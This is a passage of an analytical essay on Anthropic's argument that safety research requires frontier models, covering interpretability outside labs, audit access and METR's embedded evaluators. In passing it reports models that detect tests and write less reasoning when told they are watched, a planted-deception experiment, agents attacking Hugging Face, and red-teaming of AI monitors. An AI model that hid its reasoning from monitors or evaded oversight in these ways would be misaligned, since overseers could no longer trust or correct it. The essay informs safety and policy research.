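Karpf predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals when they got in its way, and the evidence is mixed. The October draft was weaker than the June framework, as he would have expected. The November principles were stronger than either, although they would restrict the company more. Public criticism may explain the change, or the draft may never have represented what Amodei wanted. But the principles are an outline in an essay, while the October draft was a bill that Anthropic's staff gave to legislators. Until they circulate a bill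 that matches the principles, it is reasonable to give the draft considerable weight.

### Why a rule that helps its proposer can still be a good one

Suppose careful testing delays each new model by a month. A company that tests voluntarily loses a month of sales to rivals that don't, and after a few releases it will be tempted to stop. A law that makes everyone test removes that disadvantage, and the public also benefits because the rivals' models get tested. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, and it is a good one. The fact that Anthropic would benefit from such a law is not by itself a reason to oppose it.

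The benefit to Anthropic does give people a reason to check whether the rule makes sense without taking the company's word for it. At least one of its main ideas makes sense on its own. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, because some of the danger comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, and because a rule based on a model's technical characteristics may soon be out of date. They noted that American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, since their products also change quickly. Dean Ball later worked for the Trump White House, so he is not an obvious ally of Anthropic.

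Ketan Ramakrishnan later called the draft bill "astonishingly bad". Somebody can therefore favour rules aimed at the largest developers, as Anthropic does, and still reject its draft. A proposer's interests are most likely to show in details that few people read, such as who licenses the evaluators or what a judge must consider before stopping a model. Safety groups that have no models to sell are useful judges of these details. They joined Anthropic in supporting the Massachusetts bill, but prominent safety advocates came out against Anthropic's federal draft within days of reading it.

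## The reply that only frontier developers can do the research

Anthropic's main answer to the charge of inconsistency predates the essay that provoked it. The company holds that researchers who want to make powerful AI safe have to work on the most powerful models available, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. If that is right, the research requires scaling, and a company can do both without contradicting itself.

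The fullest version of the argument is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that a major reason for its existence was its belief that safety research has to include frontier models. It granted that things might have been otherwise, since one could imagine researchers learning enough from smaller models, but "we don't believe that's the situation we're in". It gave four reasons:

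1. Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in models close to human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them.
3. Researchers need to know how safety methods, and the models' own properties, change as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it.

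Anthropic also acknowledged that this kind of research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with models far behind the frontier. The company called this a difficult trade-off and promised to balance the two risks.

Anthropic has repeated the argument ever since, but its emphasis has changed. In July 2023 co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". Anthropic denied any contradiction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its document on the character and values it wants its models to have, and called its position "a calculated bet". It said that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. By October 2026 Amodei was mostly talking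 about influence. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company exerting them is at the frontier.

These statements combine four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Some behaviours and structures appear only in the largest models | Findings that smaller models can't reproduce | Studying frontier models |
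| Only the developer has the weights, training data and intermediate versions | Outsiders failing even when a developer lends them these things | Working inside a developer |
| Only a rich company can pay for the computing and staff | The price of the experiments, apart from the price of building the model | A large source of money |
| Only a leading company can make rivals adopt the results | Practices that rivals copied because the leader had them | Staying in front |

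Only the claim about rivals is a reason for one company to be ahead of the others.

### Dangers that small models don't have

There is good evidence that new behaviours come with more capable models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Around half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested. When testers told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought (the written log of its reasoning), it wrote down much less. Researchers can't learn much about this problem from a model too weak to recognise a test. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors its models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, and that it may not discover these until after release.

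Smaller models can still stand in for larger ones in some experiments. In 2023, Anthropic planned to train dangerous traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, and then study the traits there. A Vox reporter watched the company plan one such experiment. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then test whether ordinary training with human feedback removed the deception. Kaplan warned that the training might remove it every time, and Hubinger answered that this could mean they hadn't tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. An experiment like this can show whether a training method removes a flaw that researchers planted, but not whether a much stronger model would develop the flaw by itself or hide it better.

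The claim is weaker for the structures that interpretability researchers look for. Anthropic argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability was more tractable than people assumed, using examples of circuits in image models and mechanisms in small language models. Its best-known results since then came from a medium-sized model and a small one. Researchers can develop a method on smaller models, though they still have to check whether it works on the largest ones, which Amodei describes as "more complicated still".

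But suppose the claim is entirely true, and some danger appears only in models ten times as large as today's. Researchers can't study that danger until somebody builds such a model, and nobody needs protection from it until then. The claim is therefore a reason to build the larger model only if someone else will build it anyway. Anthropic's constitution includes this condition, the premise that critics of the 2025 essay disputed.

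### Whether researchers need the next model

Researchers can need access to a frontier model without needing anyone to build its successor. Rodriguez points out that if every company stopped training stronger models tomorrow, people could still use the current ones and researchers could still study them.

Amodei agrees that there is plenty to study. In September 2026, while explaining what companies would do with the time they gained from pacing, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, safety researchers won't run out of things to learn from current models in the year or two he hoped to gain, so running out can't be the reason for training the next model.

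In the same passage he compared the models of 2023 to bacteria, too simple to teach anyone much about alignment. That supports the reply, because if he is right, a company that had stopped scaling in 2023 to concentrate on safety would have learned little in three years about deception or autonomous agents, though it could still have studied circuits.

Together, the two remarks imply that models became worth slowing down for sometime between 2023 and 2026. After that point, the case for building another generation to learn from it is much weaker. A defender could answer that people in 2029 may see the models of 2026 as bacteria too. That may be true, but the same could be said of any model, so the argument would justify scaling forever. To use it and still be willing to stop, Anthropic would have to say what a model must be able to do to be good enough to study.

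Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that it can separate the two activities. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that while the company held back its next big training run, it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related projects, where they evidently had work to do without the new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes another measure. For 14 days after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but safety researchers may use it. The blog complains that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. That weakens the rule as a restraint, but Anthropic must think the distinction is usable if it wrote the rule.

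### Access that a developer could lend

Anthropic made its strongest claim about access in a footnote to the 2023 statement. It wrote that API access, which lets customers send text to a model and receive its answers, isn't enough for effective safety research. For interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning, it wrote, "it's necessary to develop AI systems internally".

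The claim about APIs is right for interpretability. A researcher who wants to train a sparse autoencoder needs the numbers a model computes internally, and an ordinary API doesn't supply them. But the researcher's employer doesn't need to have built the model. The autoencoder works just as well on somebody else's model if its weights are openly available or the owner grants white-box access, meaning permission to inspect the weights and internal activity.

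Some projects need more than the finished weights. In the 2023 statement, Anthropic described efforts to trace a model's outputs back to its training data, to tell whether a worrying answer merely repeats something in that data or has become part of how the model behaves. Researchers need the training data to do this, and they need versions of the model saved during training to find out when a feature first appeared. Developers could lend these too, though they are more sensitive because a rival could use them to copy the training.

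The developers' monopoly on this research is partly their own doing. Most outsiders can't study the inside of Claude because Anthropic doesn't let them, and the same is true of other closed models. Anthropic has since proposed embedded evaluators, a few outside assessors with continuing access like an employee's. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as the finished models. If outsiders can do that job, a researcher doesn't have to work for a frontier developer to study its models in depth.

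Lending models to outside researchers is harder than it sounds. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi in December 2026, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had both done well to let evaluators in but weren't giving them the full access they had promised. He attributed this to trade secrets, which even a well-meaning company has to protect, and which make the arrangement expensive and annoying. Lending also increases the risk of theft. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving its most sensitive models to highly restricted computers to protect the weights. Each additional visitor makes the weights harder to protect. These are good reasons to lend to few people under strict conditions, but university scientists accept similar conditions when they visit secure laboratories.

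Anthropic has a better argument than the one in its footnote. If it stopped building models, its researchers would depend on OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI for access, and those companies could refuse it, charge for it, or withdraw it if the findings embarrassed them. Working on Anthropic's own models avoids that risk, though Anthropic could still restrict the research itself. A law requiring developers to give outside researchers access would remove most of the advantage.

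### Who can pay for it

Vox reported in 2023 that Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years, and remarked that one could find it "more than a little self-serving" for a company to say it needs billions to do safety research. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, answered that the company was open with investors and might not be right for them if they cared only about returns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives it some legal protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximise profit. These points concern the company's motives, but the claim that only frontier developers can do the research also depends on what the research costs.

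Building a frontier model costs vastly more than most studies of it. Amodei himself wrote in 2025, when he was trying to interest academics in interpretability, that "many parts" of the field don't need huge computing resources. Some of the work is still beyond most university budgets, such as training an autoencoder with 34 million features for a commercial model. But his remark contradicts the strong claim that only a rich company can do worthwhile work.

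The sums have grown a great deal since 2023. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Yudkowsky and his co-writers, who think interpretability has barely begun, favour spending $1 billion on it, which is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. One week may not be typical, and safety researchers also benefit from models that the other 94 per cent helped to create. Even so, the cost of safety research alone can't explain a business of this size.

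A defender can reply that investors provided the cash only because they expect a leading AI company. They would not have given $141 billion to an institute that studied other people's models, and no government or charity has offered that much. This is probably true, but it also means that the money comes with the investors' expectations. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a company at the frontier has to keep releasing them in a steady, overlapping sequence.

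Anthropic was freer to hold back its models when it was small. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude later, when the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. This let the company study a frontier model without speeding up the race much. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it kept its Mythos models from general release between February and June and offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence. But the company has promised to buy computing power worth more than $500 billion, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, or roughly $800 billion, as Mowshowitz reads the filing. It can't hold models back for long because it needs sales to pay for that computing power.

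Developers' staff support the claim better than their computing power does. The more than 100 people whom Anthropic moved to safety projects in November already knew how its models worked, and the earlier transfers came mostly from the teams that train and run those models. A university couldn't have hired these people at short notice, and people gain that kind of experience only by working on frontier models.

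### The race to the top

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says the race to the top means that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible and lets something like market forces spread them, not that it competes to finish safe AI before others finish the unsafe kind. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match them. Detailed public risk reports help society oversee the whole industry.

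To explain the effect on hiring, he says that many recruits tell him they joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He does not name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, calls this a cool dynamic but worries that it could mislead rivals, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire whatever Anthropic is proud of.

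Embedded evaluators look like a success for the strategy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's example may well have caused this, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite inspectors, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) argues more generally that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic raised their standards, because pressure from regulators could have had the same effect.

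Practices that lose a company customers are a harder test of the race to the top, and Amodei's October reply to Calvin describes two. He lists them as sacrifices Anthropic has made, but both count against his strategy. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block some legitimate biology, and he says competitors "sometimes sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities". He also believes that Anthropic is still the only frontier developer that refuses to sell AI services to companies under Chinese control, which would mean that no rival has followed its example. Competition can also push standards down. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The two Anthropic cases don't refute Amodei's strategy, but they suggest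 that rivals are less willing to copy a practice that loses sales than one that is popular or cheap.

Interpretability may depend less on market position than other practices do. Anyone can read a published paper about sparse autoencoders, whether it comes from the leading company or the one in fifth place. Google DeepMind gave the method a lower priority because simpler ones did better in its tests, not because of Anthropic's market position.

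Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field, though he thinks it can "pull others upward with more force". He adds in a footnote that, contrary to a common assumption, the race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind, though not "quite as powerfully". This is hard to reconcile with a remark that Calvin criticized Anthropic for: "you can't do safety from second place". The remark was made after the White House agreement with AI companies that September. According to thezvi, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items on Calvin's list better.

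His October and November statements are easier to reconcile. Several companies can be at the frontier at once, but only one can lead. If being at the frontier matters hugely and being first matters only a little, Anthropic could have a reason to stay close behind the leader. It would give up a little influence and put less pressure on everyone else to hurry. The time gained might also be small, since the companies are only months apart, and Amodei doesn't estimate either the influence lost or the time gained. But the pressure seems to be growing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

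### The version that survives

A weaker form of the reply is sound. Some safety research, including any serious test of whether interpretability tools still work on the strongest models, requires those models and deeper access to them than customers get. While other companies keep building such models and give outside researchers little access, people who care about safety have good reason to want a developer of their own near the frontier. They can also expect it to have some influence on its rivals.

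This reply supports Anthropic's decision to build frontier models, but it doesn't show that the company has to be first or train each new generation as soon as it can. It also depends on what other developers do. If all frontier developers paused together and opened their existing models to researchers, safety research would give Anthropic no reason to start again until researchers had exhausted what they could learn from those models. Amodei opposes a pause, but he doesn't cite safety researchers' need for the next model as a reason.

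## How much interpretability research can be done outside frontier companies

Interpretability is a good test of the claim that safety research needs a frontier developer, because much of the field works somewhere else. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviewed what researchers still had to solve, and only five of the 29 authors worked for a frontier developer:

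| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits and other independent research groups | 13 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Frontier developers (Anthropic and Google DeepMind) | 5 |
| Specialist companies | 2 |

The review's author list shows that people without a frontier model of their own help to set the field's agenda, but it isn't a representative sample of the field. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the review together for the funder Schmidt Sciences, and six of the authors were its own staff. Authors also move between organisations. Tom McGrath, who is listed under the start-up Goodfire, had worked on interpretability at DeepMind, and one of the three Anthropic authors did the work before joining. The list also doesn't show who has the computing power.

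Many of the problems on that agenda don't require a frontier model either. Sharkey and colleagues write that current methods for splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. They also want better ways to check explanations, including benchmarks. A university group can work on both problems with small models. Other goals depend more on the strongest models, such as monitoring an AI system for signs of dangerous reasoning or predicting which abilities it will gain in training.

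### Methods that began on small models

Anthropic made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) famous, but it wasn't alone in developing them. In September 2023, a small team outside the frontier companies, which included Lee Sharkey, published SAE results on open language models with up to 410 million weights. Anthropic announced its result on a one-layer model a few weeks later. Inventing the method didn't require a commercial model, but Anthropic needed one in 2024 to provide evidence that SAEs still worked, at least in part, on a model people were paying to use.

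One of the most complete explanations of a neural network comes from a tiny one. Neel Nanda and colleagues published it in 2023, from work he did before he joined Google DeepMind. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A person would add the numbers and subtract p if the total was too big. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle, and to add the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

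cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

Here w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/p, so two numbers that differ by p land on the same point of the circle, and the network needs no separate step to take the remainder. The network then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It did this for several values of w at once and added the scores, which gave the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

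The researchers also followed the network through its training. It memorised its examples first, and the circular method developed slowly while performance on new examples hardly improved. So outsiders have studied how a model's internals change during training, in a network small enough to explain almost completely. A language model has no single formula to find, so success on this problem doesn't show that anyone could explain Claude in the same way.

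### How large a model outsiders can study

Outsiders can study very large models too, if somebody publishes the weights. In April 2025 Goodfire released SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Like Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, they covered a single layer. The table sets this beside other work on features and circuits:

| Date | Who did it | Model | Weights |
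|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Small outside team | Pythia models | Up to 410 million |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not published |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Not published |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion |
| 2026 | Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion |

The Goodfire project makes it hard to argue that only a frontier developer can handle a model as large as R1, though outsiders can't say whether R1 is larger than Claude 3 Sonnet because frontier developers keep the sizes of their models secret. The obstacle is money, since R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight and would fill more than eight of the 80-gigabyte processors that many research groups use, before anyone has trained an SAE. Most academic work therefore uses models closer in size to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers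 have repeated Anthropic's basic feature extraction and steering on that model family, though they found the steering fragile.

Open-weight models also trail the frontier. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models gives a rough idea of the delay. This matters little to researchers developing a method that will take five or ten years to mature. But it is too long for those trying to catch a dangerous model before it does harm, because the model may have been in use for most of a year before outsiders can study the internals of a comparable one. The comparable model will also have been trained differently and may not share the flaw.

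The delay could also grow, because outsiders depend on companies to publish weights. A company can stop publishing them if it finds its models too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

### Company tools and shared machines

Frontier developers have paid for some of the best tools that outsiders use. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of several hundred SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, so a student can look up a feature without training an SAE. A second release in December 2025 covered the Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion weights. In May 2025 Anthropic helped publish software for drawing attribution graphs, the kind of diagram used in the Dallas example, for small open models including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

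These releases support both sides of the argument. They show that outside researchers can do the work once the expensive part is finished, but also that a company often finishes that part. The releases were generous, because Google and Anthropic could have kept the tools private. But neither company opened its best models, so an outsider can use Anthropic's method to trace a circuit in a Google or Meta model but not in Claude.

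Shared computing facilities solve part of the cost problem without a company's help. Researchers at Northeastern University lead the National Deep Inference Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation funded with $9 million. The facility keeps large open-weight models running on its own computers. A researcher sends it a short program that specifies which internal numbers to read or change, and the facility runs the experiment and returns the results. Many researchers can share one copy of a model, and they have worked on models as large as Llama 3.1 405B without owning the machines to run them. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus, more than 15,000 times the facility's grant.

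A similar arrangement could work for closed models. Researchers only need someone to run their experiments and return the numbers, so the company could keep the weights on its own computers. It would have to limit what it returned, because enough internal numbers could help a rival copy the model, but it could still offer far more than an ordinary API does.

### What stays inside

Outsiders have difficulty studying how a frontier model changes during training, mainly because companies don't release the intermediate versions. But EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published 154 saved versions of each of its Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights, so that anyone could watch features and abilities appear. The Allen Institute for AI has published training data and intermediate versions for its OLMo models. Researchers can use these models to study most questions about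 training, but not what happens when a model is much more capable.

The public can't inspect unreleased models or even send them questions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and still hadn't released them on 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, published a report on the company. The report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's own staff were already using internal models to speed up their research.

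If a company uses a model to build the next one, the risk begins before the first model is released. Outside researchers who wait for open weights will be too late to help with that risk, however good their methods are, so they need the company to give them access before release.

### What a look inside adds to an audit

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues, most of them outside the companies, argued that auditors can't do a rigorous job if they can only send a model questions and read the answers. White-box access would let them do at least three more things.

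Auditors with access to a model's weights could search for jailbreaks efficiently. Instead of guessing, they could calculate how a small change in the prompt would change the answer, and move step by step towards a prompt that breaks the safeguards. They could also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. And they could use interpretability to examine its internal activity for signs of something that its answers don't reveal. Casper's group also wanted auditors to see things outside the model, such as its training data and the developer's internal tests, because these would help them decide where to look.

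White-box access is already useful for retraining models and searching for jailbreaks, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether SAEs or other interpretability methods succeed. The case for access to closed models is much stronger if interpretability does succeed, because Amodei's central worry is a model that answers every question well while hiding what it is doing.

### What companies lent before September 2026

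Governments began by testing how models behave. In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, under voluntary agreements with the developer. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90 per cent of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36 per cent of the harder apprentice-level ones, and that some jailbreaks got it to give answers it should have withheld. These results are useful, but an auditor can get all of them by observing the model's behaviour.

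METR began with informal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had piloted some pre-release tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had received computing credits and some non-public access. It wanted formal agreements that guaranteed access but had none.

A routine pre-release test could still be quite limited in 2026. METR (2026) got API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested the model on five tasks to see how much it might speed up AI research. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. METR did not try to assess whether the model was aligned.

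Some other projects went deeper. METR lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which one of its employees attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published an account of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. A few outsiders can evidently find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed.

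METR ran a joint pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the joint publication, but any of them could leave before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability". A company with something serious to hide could have left, so the four that stayed took less risk than it might seem.

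### What embedded evaluators have been allowed to see

Amodei promised more in September 2026. He wanted embedded evaluators to examine a company's models and training, report incidents, and check whether the company follows its own safety practices. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have company computers and office space, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access to internal systems as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

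Anthropic has three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators see | Who decides on publication | Who was there in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | Evaluators, subject to redactions | Nobody named |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee sees | Evaluators, subject to redactions | METR |

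At the highest level, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company telling staff that they may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

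These terms followed a dispute over editorial control. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cited people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over publications on 5 October. Amodei had promised evaluators a right to publish key findings "without editorial control" more than three weeks earlier. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. With new evaluators, it kept a right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

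Companies have reason to worry about leaks. People who evaluate one developer today may evaluate another next year, and METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key it used for public AI models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit the risk, the METR team at Anthropic works in isolation, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters heard about measures that went further, including having company employees watch the evaluators work. That would protect trade secrets but might make staff less willing to talk.

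### What deep access revealed, and what Anthropic removed

A separate METR project shows what outsiders can learn from private data. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

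Anthropic had reported in the technical document for one of its models that progress was running at 1.7 times the earlier rate. With this access, METR got 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's figure falls within that interval, so the two are compatible. But an outsider with only public models would have produced an out-of-date estimate of the company's progress.

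In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. As an independent reviewer should, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could also support more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they mostly cannot see.

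Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot", he wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The second reason is a good one if the redacted details would help rivals. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead, and only people who have seen them can say how much each reason explains the redactions.

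McCandlish added that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before it. In this project Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while the embedded team's agreement limits redactions to narrow categories. Still, Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and if those categories cover it, the embedded team's reports may lack the same kind of evidence.

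### Whether the evaluators are independent

Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. The evidence for these complaints differs a lot, so they are better considered separately.

Karpf questions the evaluators' independence by asking who pays them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the person at the next desk to apply for that person's job, and if they are paid the same, he expects the money to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He also notes that the AI safety community is very small.

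METR offers a partial answer. It takes no payment for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would cover some 177 salaries of $400,000 for a year if METR spent it on nothing else, so it doesn't have to pay its staff apprentice wages. But they can still leave for a developer, and METR can't match what companies offer their top engineers. Karpf is also right that this is a small world, since METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she started it.

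An evaluator's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its funding structure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that wanted above all to please Anthropic would have left that out. One awkward finding doesn't prove that METR would publish a much more damaging one, but it makes the charge of capture less plausible.

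The Hugging Face investigation is stronger evidence for the critics. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

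Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even without a threat from a company, evaluators can feel pressure to soften a report if they believe that a harsh one could lose them access next time, and that less access would leave the public worse informed. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation as well as broad access and control over findings.

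### Six people and no power to stop anything

The complaint about staff is right if the job is to audit the whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He would still rather have the six than none, and thinks the test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

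Six people can do a smaller job well. In the exercise on Anthropic's monitoring systems, one METR employee found real weaknesses in three weeks. But as with scanning a model, finding one fault is much easier than showing there are none, so the group's reports of faults should carry more weight than its reports of finding none.

More money may not fix this quickly, because outside groups and frontier developers want the same researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding.

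Gyges is correct that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, though Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. As of October 2026, no law required Anthropic to keep giving METR access. The White House accord that AI companies signed that September calls for independent evaluation, but it doesn't specify how evaluation should work and isn't legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which benefits the companies even if they choose well.

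A defender can reply that somebody has to go first, and that a voluntary scheme gives legislators a model to copy. Amodei's November principles would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, so he apparently accepts that goodwill isn't enough. If Congress passed such a law and a public body chose or licensed the evaluators, most of Karpf's objection would no longer apply. Until then, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it is willing to accept the bad publicity.

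### Embedded evaluators and interpretability

METR's access to Anthropic falls slightly short of what interpretability research needs. Its six risk assessors have company laptops and can read internal reports, question engineers and examine how Anthropic trains its models. But they aren't allowed to see the architecture, which makes it harder to trace a circuit in Claude. Training an SAE on one layer takes little more than that layer's activations, whereas an attribution graph spans many layers, and building one requires knowing how they connect. Clubic reports that Anthropic will try to share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it, subject to internal approval, so an outsider may be able to trace a circuit in Claude with the company's permission.

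In the meantime, outside evaluators could test Anthropic's interpretability tools without building any themselves. They could plant flaws in a model for Anthropic to find, much like the exercise Amodei described in 2025, and publish the results. This would reveal little about the model's architecture and would give the public an independent measurement of how well the tools work on a model whose internals only Anthropic can access.

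## Whether interpretability works and affects what is released

Interpretability research is hard to call safety-washing if it finds real faults in a model and the company then retrains the model or holds it back. The charge is easier to believe if the findings appear in a launch document but change nothing. There is now a fair amount of public evidence on whether the tools work, but much less on whether companies act on the findings.

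An interpretability tool can also work but add little. Finding a planted flaw by looking inside a model is impressive, but the company gains little if someone could find the same flaw in an hour by searching the training data.

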